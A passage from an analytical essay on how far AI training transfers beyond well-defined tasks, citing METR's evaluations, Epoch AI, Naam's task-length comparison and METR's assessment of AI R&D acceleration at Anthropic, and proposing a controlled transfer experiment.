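Yet METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. An evaluation could presumably meet a basic standard and still not be worth using. The remaining gap between checkable work and judgement fits Foody's view that training has a limited reach. The improvement over the year fits the laboratories' view, but it would also fit Foody's if the laboratories had bought data for this kind of work. METR had only a few such tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz said tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

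A similar gap exists between well-defined tasks and ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's tests. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Some of the difference may come from how the companies measure their employees' tasks, but it suggests that practice on well-defined problems transfers only partly to messier work, even within the same company.

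Overall scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with purchased data, such as more computing power, better pretraining or faster research. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. That help might include building environments, but outsiders can't tell how much because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of what it did see had "multiple plausible interpretations".

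A laboratory could test transfer directly by training two copies of a large model in the same way, except for adding legal tasks to one copy's training, and comparing them in law, medicine and other fields. Foody's experiment, which trained GLM 4.7 on tasks in simulated companies, was similar, but he gave no figures for other kinds of test.
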